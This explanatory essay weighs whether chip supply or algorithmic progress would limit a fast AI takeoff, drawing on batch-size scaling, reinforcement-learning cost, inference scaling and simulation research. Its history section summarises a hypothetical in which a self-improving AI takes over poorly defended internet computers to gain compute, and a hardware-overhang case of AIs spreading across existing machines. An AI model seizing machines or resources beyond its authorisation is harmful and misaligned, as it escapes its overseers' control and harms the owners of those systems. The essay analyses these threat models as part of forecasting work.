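# Hardware or algorithms: which limits a fast AI takeoff?

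## What does it mean to ask whether hardware or algorithms limit a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff is a move from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them within about a year or less. Such an AI would have advantages over people because it could copy itself, practise a skill in many copies at once and run large simulations before acting. Each of these takes computing power, so the supply of chips limits how far the AI can use them, and chip factories take years to build. Better algorithms, meaning better procedures for learning and reasoning, get more ability from existing chips, and an AI able to do research could search for them itself. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would hold a takeoff back, or whether AI could find algorithms that end the shortage within months.

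### Three uses of compute

Compute usually means the number of calculations the available chips can do. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

An AI company uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the long final run in which a program adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often by training small models with and without a proposed change and comparing them. Inference compute goes into running the trained model, either to answer customers' questions or to do research inside the company.

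The same chips can often serve all three purposes, but not at the same time. A company that uses half its chips to run AI researchers has only the other half for testing what those researchers propose and for training the next model. Copies and simulations use inference compute. Practice uses inference compute while the copies attempt a task, and training compute when the company updates the model with what they learned.

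### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. If a new method matches an older model using a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10^26 operations. This year it has twice as many chips, so a run of the same length performs 2 × 10^26 operations, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 2 × 3 = 6 times, because last year's methods would have needed 6 × 10^26 operations to produce the new model. The company could have achieved the same growth with six times the chips and last year's methods, or with last year's number of chips and methods six times as efficient. If a takeoff is too short for new chip factories to be built, only the last option is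 available.

The multiplication is a convenient simplification. It treats an efficiency gain as equally large at every scale, whereas some improvements yield larger gains with more compute. It also covers only training. A method that needs only a third of the compute to train a model may not change the compute needed to run it, in which case the same chips will run no more AI researchers than before.

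### What makes a limit binding

Research needs both thinking and experiments, and a lack of either slows it. The limit is the input whose increase would speed progress most, and it can move from one input to the other. Suppose a research project takes eight weeks of thinking and coding, then two weeks of trial runs on the company's chips, and doubling the chips halves the time for the trials. Then AI systems take over the thinking and coding and do it ten times as fast.

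| Who does the thinking | Time per project | With thinking twice as fast | With twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 + 2 = 10 weeks | 4 + 2 = 6 weeks | 8 + 1 = 9 weeks |
| AI, ten times as fast | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 weeks | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 weeks |

While people do the thinking, research labour is the binding limit. Once AI does it, compute becomes the binding limit, even though the company has lost no chips. Progress is still more than three times as fast as when people did the thinking, so a binding limit need not stop progress. But as long as the trials stay the same, even faster thinking can't shorten a project to less than two weeks. The AI might use its speed to design smaller trials that yield as much information, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is over how far that could go.

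The same arithmetic applies to any tool that helps its makers do their work. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives Google as an example. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time. The improvement may be radical for the product, but it barely changes how fast Google makes the next one.

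A limit on how fast AI improves also differs from a limit on how capable it can become. A fixed stock of chips presumably caps capability, even with perfect algorithms. If that cap is far above human ability, there is still room for a takeoff, and what matters is how quickly AI can approach the cap.

### How the question developed up to 2017

The idea of a takeoff goes back at least to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could build improved versions of itself. In this outline, the improvement might be a better chip or a better program. Good thought the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human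 thought or both, which makes knowledge the scarce resource.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on self-improving AI, distinguished the two inputs more clearly in 2008, when they debated the speed of takeoff in a series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for a sudden takeoff. Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his view as one in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others a place to start from. On this view, one project's algorithms are unlikely to get far ahead of everything else.

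Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, emphasized insight, calling hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" and expecting a jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook of the field. But much of the post is about hardware. It describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it plans to itself. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make its self-improvement only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five, before counting any help from improvements made along the way. Compute is the binding limit at the start of this scenario, but the AI can soon overcome it by getting access to the many chips that already exist.

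Yudkowsky also argued from biology. Hominid brains grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But four chimpanzees together do not match one human, and he concluded that changes in the brain's "software" had almost certainly mattered more than its size. He gave no numbers for the course of a takeoff and thought it impossible to get any. One reader replied that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions has no grounds for expecting an hour or a day rather than six months. Yudkowsky answered that the range of speeds people would find manageable is narrow, so an AI would probably be slower or faster than that. This argument about odds does not establish which input would run short.

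Another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, contains a relevant thought experiment. He asks how much the next generation of chips would slow down if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work with computers from 1998. He also asks how much progress would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which would give them more speed but no new knowledge. This is the test for a binding limit, because it changes one input, holds the others fixed and looks at the rate of progress. Yudkowsky said he could not answer because he did not work at Intel.

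Bostrom's 2014 book defines the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of algorithms was hard to judge, but could be very low if everything were ready except for a single insight. The recalcitrance of hardware could also be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. Bostrom therefore did not have to choose between the two. He expected effort to rise as investors took notice and the AI began to contribute to its own improvement, and concluded that a fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years) takeoff was likely.

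The discussion under the guide includes a good objection to the part about hardware. If chips are cheap and helpful, a project would already be using a great many by the time its AI reached human level, and the easy gain from buying more would be gone. The guide also gives a small piece of evidence about research effort. Public funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the indicators of technical progress the guide cites had surprisingly little relation to the funding, and some were almost straight lines. This one quickly chosen case can't settle how research responds to effort, but it does show that increasing one input may do little if something else is limiting progress.

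Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) drew on the psychology of expertise. Human experts learn to recognise patterns and use them to simulate what will happen next, and Sotala asked how far an AI could surpass people at both. Having a larger working memory, weighing more possibilities at once and practising on many examples in parallel all seem to depend on computing power, so hardware could limit what the AI can do. Sotala suggested that the AI might get around this limit by first specialising in fields such as programming and theoretical computer science, then using that skill to develop better-optimised algorithms. He considered hardware progress hard to predict, but thought that algorithms could advance through "mostly theoretical and mathematical research".

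The paper doesn't estimate how much compute such research could save. It says takeoff could be very fast if the missing insights are only a matter of scaling up what the AI already does. The abstract of Sotala's 2016 draft treated a rise to dominance within "mere days or weeks" as plausible, but the revised abstract omits that phrase.

### Two simple answers

One answer is that hardware limits the speed of a takeoff. A takeoff that lasts months has to run on the chips that exist when it begins, plus those that factories already operating can deliver. Faster thinking does not speed up factory construction, at least not in proportion. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued more generally that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. *Superintelligence 6* applies this point to Bostrom's argument.

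Those who hold this view also expect software gains to run out. The forum post *Why AI May Not Foom* gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient. Its makers can double its efficiency twice, and after that only better hardware helps. The number of possible doublings depends on the starting efficiency. A program that is 1% efficient can double its efficiency more than six times, and one that is 0.01% efficient can do so thirteen times. According to the post, nobody can compute the most efficient program for a problem in the general case, so there is no general way to tell how much a program can still improve.

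The other answer is that algorithms limit how fast a takeoff can be. A better algorithm is text, so once someone has written it, a company can copy it to every chip it owns within a day. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's employer was called before 2013, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and did not expect faster chips to solve it. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, considers the case where that insight comes late and cheap computing power is already plentiful, known as a hardware overhang. AIs could then spread across the existing machines until they outnumbered people.

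How much a day of copying achieves depends on the kind of algorithm being copied. A more efficient way to run a model helps as soon as the new code is in place, but a better way for models to learn helps only after someone has trained a model with it, which uses a great deal of compute and can take months. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made a similar point in 2008, suggesting that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimized, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections that it would struggle to reorganize. That description fits today's models rather well.

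Someone also has to find the insight before it can spread. If theory and mathematics are enough, as Sotala supposed, the AI needs only the compute it uses to think. If the search takes large trial runs, the AI also needs chips for those, so the chip shortage limits the search for a way around it.

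## How much can an AI gain from practising in many copies at once?

When an AI learns by practice, thousands of copies can attempt tasks at the same time and share what they learn. Past a certain number, extra copies hardly speed up learning, so even a project with plenty of chips has to do part of its practice in sequence.

### How copies pool their experience

All copies of a language model start with the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, each copy attempts a task such as a maths problem, and a program scores the result. The training software uses the attempts and scores to calculate a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would make successful attempts more likely. Because the copies have identical weights, the software can average the gradients from all the attempts, update the weights once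 and send the new weights to every copy. The attempts used for one update are called a batch.

People can't combine experience this way. No two brains have the same connections, and nobody can read the changes that practice made in one brain and write them into another. A surgeon can describe a thousand operations to a student, but the student still has to practise.

The copies can keep practising while the weights change. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used some chips to generate attempts and others to learn from them. After each update, the learning chips sent new weights to the generating chips, which continued their half-finished attempts. Chips were idle less often, so the model reached about the same level with less compute, although some of the attempts it learned from were generated with slightly outdated weights.

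### The budget for copies

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fixed supply of chips can perform only so many operations per second, and these have to cover every token that every copy produces:

number of copies × tokens per second per copy × operations per token = operations per second

The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives rough values. A large model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. A single copy produces only about 50 tokens per second, because each token depends on the ones before it and takes some 200 large multiplications in a row. At 10^12 operations per token, a fully used H100 produces 1,000 tokens per second. That is enough for 20 copies at 50 tokens per second, 40 copies at half that speed, or 40 full-speed copies of a model that needs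 half as many operations per token. Ten thousand H100s could run 200,000 copies of the large model at 50 tokens per second.

Real systems fall well short of this. The research institute Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, the initial training on text. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model, reports well below 10% for the training that followed pretraining. At 10% of peak, ten thousand chips would run 20,000 copies.

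When few copies are running, adding more can take very little extra time. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token, and one reading can serve many copies. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected four times as many attempts per update on the same chips in 1.74 times the time. This saving ends once the chip's arithmetic units are fully busy.

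A company can't make one copy 200,000 times as fast by giving it all the company's chips, because the copy still has to generate tokens one after another. Purpose-built chips could make a single copy faster. In the discussion under the post on clock speeds, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a model with a circuit for every connection could run about a million times as fast as a brain. This would take about 310,000 times the chip area, even for a model the size of GPT-3.5. A reply questioned whether signals could cross that much silicon quickly enough, and there would be little time to build such chips during a takeoff lasting months.

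Practising also takes more compute than working. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about two operations per weight to generate a token and six more to learn from it. A company that trains its working copies on everything they do therefore needs about four times as many operations for the same output.

### Why more copies help less and less

One attempt is a poor guide to how the weights should change, because much of what happened in it was chance. Averaging over more attempts removes some of this noise. Once the averaged update is close to the true direction, doubling the number of attempts doubles the compute but produces nearly the same update.

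McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this with two quantities: the number of updates S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In reinforcement learning, the examples are attempts or single moves within them. For a batch of B examples, their result amounts to:

S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

E = Emin × (1 + B / Bcrit)

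Smin is the number of updates training would need if every batch were unlimited, and Emin is the number of examples it would need if batches were very small. The critical batch size, Bcrit, equals Emin / Smin. If there are enough chips for each update to take the same time at any batch size, the number of updates, S, measures training time, and the number of examples, E, measures compute.

| Batch size | Updates (multiple of Smin) | Examples (multiple of Emin) |
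|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Bcrit | 11 | 1.1 |
| Bcrit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × Bcrit | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × Bcrit | 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of its critical value to the critical value makes training 5.5 times as fast and takes 1.8 times the compute. Another tenfold increase makes training only 1.8 times as fast and takes 5.5 times the compute. Even an unlimited number of copies could at most double the speed reached at the critical value.

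The derivation treats the effect of each update as a simple curve and assumes the best possible step size. Neither assumption is quite true of real training, but the formula fitted most of the runs well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 examples for a small image network to at least several million for agents playing the team video game Dota 2. McCandlish and his co-authors expected it to be larger for harder tasks and for those where the reward comes late, because each attempt then provides less usable information. If so, an AI can make good use of more copies when learning a complex skill than when learning a simple one.

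### What language models can use

For pretraining, the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found nearly the same relationship with a different training method, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that model size hardly matters. Since Smin equals Emin / Bcrit, a hundred times as much data allows batches ten times as large but still requires ten times as many sequential updates, which adds training time that more chips can't remove.

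In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the limit changes during training. They took saved versions of the OLMo language models, continued training each with several batch sizes and looked for the largest that did not make the results worse. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. By increasing the batch size during training, they trained a model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly better result. They also found that a 2018 shortcut, which estimates the limit from gradient noise, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. This is a reason to distrust older figures based on it.

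Reinforcement learning more closely resembles practice, and measurements for language models appeared in 2026. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues at Tencent trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems until it solved about 77% of a set of competition questions. They used the same number of chips throughout.

| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
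| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 attempts per update added little to the total number of attempts the model needed. Beyond that, it needed 1.6 times as many. This boundary is approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals. Going from 512 to 8,192 attempts per update cut the number of updates thirteenfold but the time by only 38%, because the number of chips was fixed and they had to generate and process slightly more attempts in total. A company with sixteen times as many chips could have saved far more time.

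The threshold also depends on the training method. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model and, as companies commonly do, made several updates from each batch. Their results imply that the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 attempts to about 2,000 as they raised the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Faster learning per update therefore left less room for extra copies to help.

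These figures are much smaller than the 200,000 copies that ten thousand chips could run in theory. If the critical batch size is 10,000 attempts, a batch of 200,000 makes training at most 1.9 times as fast as a batch of 10,000 and takes about ten times the compute. But the experiments used small models and mostly maths problems. A company that trains one model on thousands of different tasks can probably use much larger batches.

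### What parallel practice has cost

Game-playing systems could gain practice almost without limit by using more chips, because a game simulator takes little computing power to run and responds without delay. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and far fewer to learn from them. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. McCandlish and colleagues describe an earlier stage of the Dota project, with tens of thousands of games running in parallel and more than a million time steps in each batch.

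For language models, running many copies takes a lot of compute, and the compute used for practice has grown quickly from a low base. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used twenty times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Training after pretraining then took more compute than pretraining itself. The share varies widely among smaller projects. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted existing models, the main stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours and all other training took 327, whereas everything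 after the main training of EngGPT2 took only about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours.

What this compute buys depends on how far the practice has already gone. Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring it and described the results with an S-shaped curve:

gain in success rate = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^k)

R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, Cmid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, spending nine times Cmid yields 90% of the possible gain, and spending ten times more than that yields about 99%. The team predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half with good accuracy. But the ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, so a larger model or harder problems can raise it.

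The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about progress across models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he concludes from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute on each answer. He thinks companies could afford the large gains so far only because they used so little compute for reinforcement learning at first. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The lack of data seems to me a good reason to doubt the exact ratio, but even a much lower ratio would make practice alone an expensive way to reach a takeoff.

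### Delays that more chips do not remove

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results before each update, which takes time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates how large a three-month pretraining run can get before this exchange becomes the main problem. Beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, chips spend so long moving data that much of their capacity is wasted. At about 2 × 10^31 operations, the run reaches a "latency wall", where adding chips no longer helps.

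The delay each time chips exchange data limits how large a model can be trained in a given time. A larger model needs more training data and therefore more updates, so each update has to finish sooner. But an update passes through all the model's layers in order, forwards and backwards, and the chips have to communicate at each stage. With 9 microseconds per exchange, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion weights.

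In a fast takeoff, three months could be a long time for a training run. If the batch size and the number of layers stay the same, the largest possible model shrinks in proportion to the training time, and the maximum training compute shrinks with the square of that time. For a three-day run, the compute limit would be about 900 times lower, at roughly 2 × 10^28 operations. That is still some 400 times the largest run known when Epoch AI made its estimate, though training would become inefficient at a smaller scale. Larger batches would raise both limits. Assuming the square-root growth in critical batch size, Epoch AI moves the start of the inefficient range for a three-month run from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 operations.

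Practice adds a delay because an attempt has to end before anyone can score it. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 16,000 tokens takes more than five minutes. In the *CantoneseLLM v2* project, attempts by the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. Generating attempts took 81–87% of the time per update. Other copies can start new attempts in the meantime, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten the long attempts.

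Some tasks also involve waiting for something other than the model. According to a report by the conference organiser AI Engineer, copies of Cursor's model practise on real coding tasks, where one attempt may finish quickly while another has to install a software package. Cursor moves work between processors to reduce the idle time. Waiting for a laboratory experiment or a machine that has to move can take hours or days. Suppose a skill takes at least 1,000 updates, and each update depends on the results of a test that lasts a day. Learning the skill then takes nearly three years, however many copies take part, unless a fast simulation can replace the test. Parallel practice is therefore most useful in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result immediately.

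### Could better learning replace practice?

An AI short of chips might look for ways to learn more from each attempt. One existing method is to train a second network, a critic, to estimate during an attempt how well it is going. The steps that helped can then get more credit, instead of every step getting the same credit for the final result. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs. The critic generally helped with small batches. With larger batches, training without a critic usually caught up, and it then needed less compute because there was no second network to train. On longer and more complex tasks, it needed larger batches to catch up, and in some simulated movement tasks it never did.

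A critic can partly substitute for copies, so it is most useful to a project that can't run many. The 2018 formulas suggest that it would do less for speed, because halving the noise in the gradient halves the critical batch size and the minimum number of examples but doesn't change the minimum number of updates. The project could reach the same result in the same time with half the copies. To finish much sooner than unlimited copies would allow, it would need a method that achieves more with each update.

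Other changes raise the limit of what practice can achieve. Khatri and colleagues found that most changes they tried mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. But calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from a 52% success rate to 61%. If their curve is right, no amount of extra practice with the old method would have closed that gap. The change was a small software correction, which supports the view that better algorithms can replace a great deal of compute. However, measuring how much it helped took long training runs.

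People become good at complex games in thousands of hours rather than thousands of years, so learning can presumably be made much more efficient. An AI that discovered how to learn more efficiently could practise with far fewer chips, but it would still have to wait a day for each result where feedback takes a day.

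## How much would larger simulations and longer search help?

Two kinds of computation, both called simulation, can reduce the need for slow tests in the real world. A numerical model, such as a weather model, uses equations to calculate what will happen next in the physical world, and a fast one can replace a slow test. An AI can also look ahead, working through possible actions and their results before choosing one, as a chess player does, and may then need fewer tests. In both cases, a thousand times the compute usually brings far less than a thousand times the benefit, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

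### Looking ahead in games

The number of possibilities grows exponentially with how far ahead a program looks. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 35^d positions. With 1,000 times the compute, a program can look only about two moves further. Alpha-beta pruning is an old method that skips moves that cannot affect the choice. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that it halves the exponent. At best, the program examines about 35^(d/2) positions, and the same extra compute adds about four moves.

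AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than older chess programs because a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. During training, the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to predict them. Later searches start from better guesses, so some of the compute used for search has a lasting benefit.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search can substitute for each other. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Ten times the training compute raised a player's Elo rating, the scale used in chess, by about 500 points until play was nearly perfect. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. With ten times the training compute,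 a player also needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. Jones had expected search to take less compute than training for the same improvement, but thought the result made sense on reflection. Search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a thousand times as much compute would allow perfect play on boards only three or four sizes larger.

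Whether these returns look poor depends partly on the unit, because they look smaller in Elo points than in odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 500-point lead means odds of about eighteen to one. Ten times the compute therefore improves the odds of winning more than tenfold. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same connection for Connect Four and Pentago, where Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so playing strength follows a power law in compute.

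### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can look ahead by writing out an idea, checking it, and going back to try another, or by making many separate attempts at the same problem. This uses inference compute, so longer reasoning on one question leaves less compute for others.

Success rates typically rise with the logarithm of compute. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds three points, a gain of thirty points takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, by Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), compared ways of using the extra compute on eight open models. No method was best in every case, but the best result for a given type of model kept improving as the budget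 grew.

The gains vary greatly by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
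| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The small gains in software are weak evidence about the value of longer reasoning in that field, because the usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The medical result is stronger evidence, because multiplying the budget by 625 made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

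The scoring also overstates the benefit of long searches. A model could submit many answers, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. Search works best where the AI can check its own results, for example by running a program or verifying a proof.

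A weak model can't solve every problem by thinking longer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy on easier mathematics levelled off below 10^16 operations per question, about ten seconds of work for a fully used H100. Accuracy on harder problems levelled off much later, but extra compute did not help with problems beyond a model's ability. McFadyen's team found that newer models usually gained more from large compute budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more reliably. Better training therefore makes longer search more useful.

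Long searches also take time. Writing 10 million tokens one after another at 50 per second would take a model more than two days. The budgets in these tests include text that the model reads, which it processes faster, so the real delay is shorter. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget this way worked best for self-contained questions and least well for tasks in which the model had to build on its earlier actions.

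### Longer thinking or larger tasks?

Ord expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require models to write many times more tokens, which would make them much more expensive to use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that much of the increase in tokens may come from models taking on larger tasks. A model that uses ten times the compute on a job that would take a person ten times as long has not become less cost-effective.

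AISI's measurements support this reply. For cybersecurity and software tasks, the compute an agent needed grew roughly as the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore took about five to ten times the compute. This held even for the successful attempt that used the least compute on each task, although individual tasks varied a lot.

AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Twenty times the compute let the models complete tasks about seven times as long, a much larger gain than the logarithmic rise in success rates suggests. An AI that can check its work could probably use a large stock of chips to run long research projects, but each project would occupy chips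 that could have run several shorter ones.

Forethought distinguishes improvements that reduce the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor from those that make extra compute more useful. An algorithm that makes performance rise faster with compute, or raises the maximum performance, helps more as the search gets longer. It may also achieve results that the old method could not reach with any realistic number of chips.

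### Finer models of the physical world

A model of an earthquake or the atmosphere divides space into cells and time into steps, then calculates how each cell changes from one step to the next. Halving the distance between grid points gives twice as many cells in each of three directions, or eight times as many in all. The time step usually has to halve as well, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one cell per step. The cost therefore rises 16 times:

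compute ∝ (1 / grid spacing)^4

A thousand times the compute makes the grid only 1,000^(1/4) = 5.6 times finer, and a million times makes it 32 times finer.

Earthquake simulation follows the same rule. Faster vibrations have shorter waves, so they need a finer grid. Farber explains in *EQSIM on Leadership Supercomputers Gives Engineers the End-to-End Ability to Assess Infrastructure* that engineers could once simulate a whole region's shaking only up to one or two vibrations per second. Vibrations of up to ten per second can damage buildings and bridges, and going from two to ten takes 5^4 = 625 times the compute. A simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area at that level uses up to 300 billion grid points.

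A finer grid does not always allow much longer predictions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every T days, an initial error e reaches the largest acceptable error E after:

forecast time = T × log2(E / e)

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only T days, the time it takes errors to double. If errors double every two days, forecasting thirty days further requires an initial error about 33,000 times smaller. If the only error came from the grid and shrank in proportion to its spacing, a thousand times the compute would extend the forecast by five days. In practice, much of the error comes from incomplete measurements, which more compute would not fix. Errors in small features such as individual storms also grow faster than errors in large weather patterns. An AI could still predict averages, such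 as the climate of a region, or take new measurements and adjust its plans.

Exact simulation of quantum systems is harder still. Describing the full state of n particles, each with two basic states, takes 2^n numbers, so each additional particle doubles the memory needed. In *Exascale Computing Project* (2025), Kothe recalls a proposal to simulate about 50 error-free quantum bits on one of the new American supercomputers. At eight bytes per number, simulating 50 would take about 9 million gigabytes, nearly all the main memory of Frontier, the first of these machines. A machine with a thousand times the memory could simulate only ten more quantum bits.

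### How approximation changes the cost

Chemists rarely need the full quantum state. A common approximation, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons in space instead of tracking every combination of their positions. In its usual form, the computing time grows with about the cube of the number of atoms. The time grows faster with more accurate methods, but some specialised methods for large molecules keep it nearly proportional to the number of atoms.

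| How the cost grows with system size n | What 1,000 times the compute allows |
|---|---|
| 2^n (exact state of two-state particles) | 10 more particles |
| n^7 (a highly accurate approximation) | 2.7 times as many atoms |
| n^3 (usual density functional theory) | 10 times as many atoms |
| n (methods with proportional cost) | 1,000 times as many atoms |

Switching to a method further down this table can help more than any plausible increase in chips, but each step down sacrifices some accuracy or limits which materials can be simulated. Researchers using Frontier, a supercomputer at the computing centre OLCF, calculated the electronic structure of proteins and organic molecules containing hundreds of thousands of atoms with a new algorithm. Even with this algorithm, the runs took from minutes to several hours on almost the whole machine.

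The US Exascale Computing Project is a broader test of how much software can add. It began in 2016, cost $1.8 billion and rewrote scientific programs for computers that perform about 10^18 operations per second. For 11 of the programs, the project measured how much more scientific work they could do than at the start. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) lists gains of 70 to 3,467 times for the nine that had passed the 50-fold target by then. Andrew Siegel, who directed the project's work on applications, explained in his part of the *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting* (2023) that 50 was the theoretical ratio between the peak speeds of the new and old machines.

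Dividing each result by 50 gives a rough estimate of what better software added. The median of the nine results, 334, gives a factor of about 7. The largest, for the earthquake program, gives about 69, close to the roughly 60-fold gains sometimes quoted for the project. These estimates probably overstate what the new algorithms added. Siegel notes that it was hard to separate the algorithms' contribution from the hardware's, and that the measure disadvantaged programs that were already well optimised at the start. The teams also had about seven years, whereas a fast takeoff might last months.

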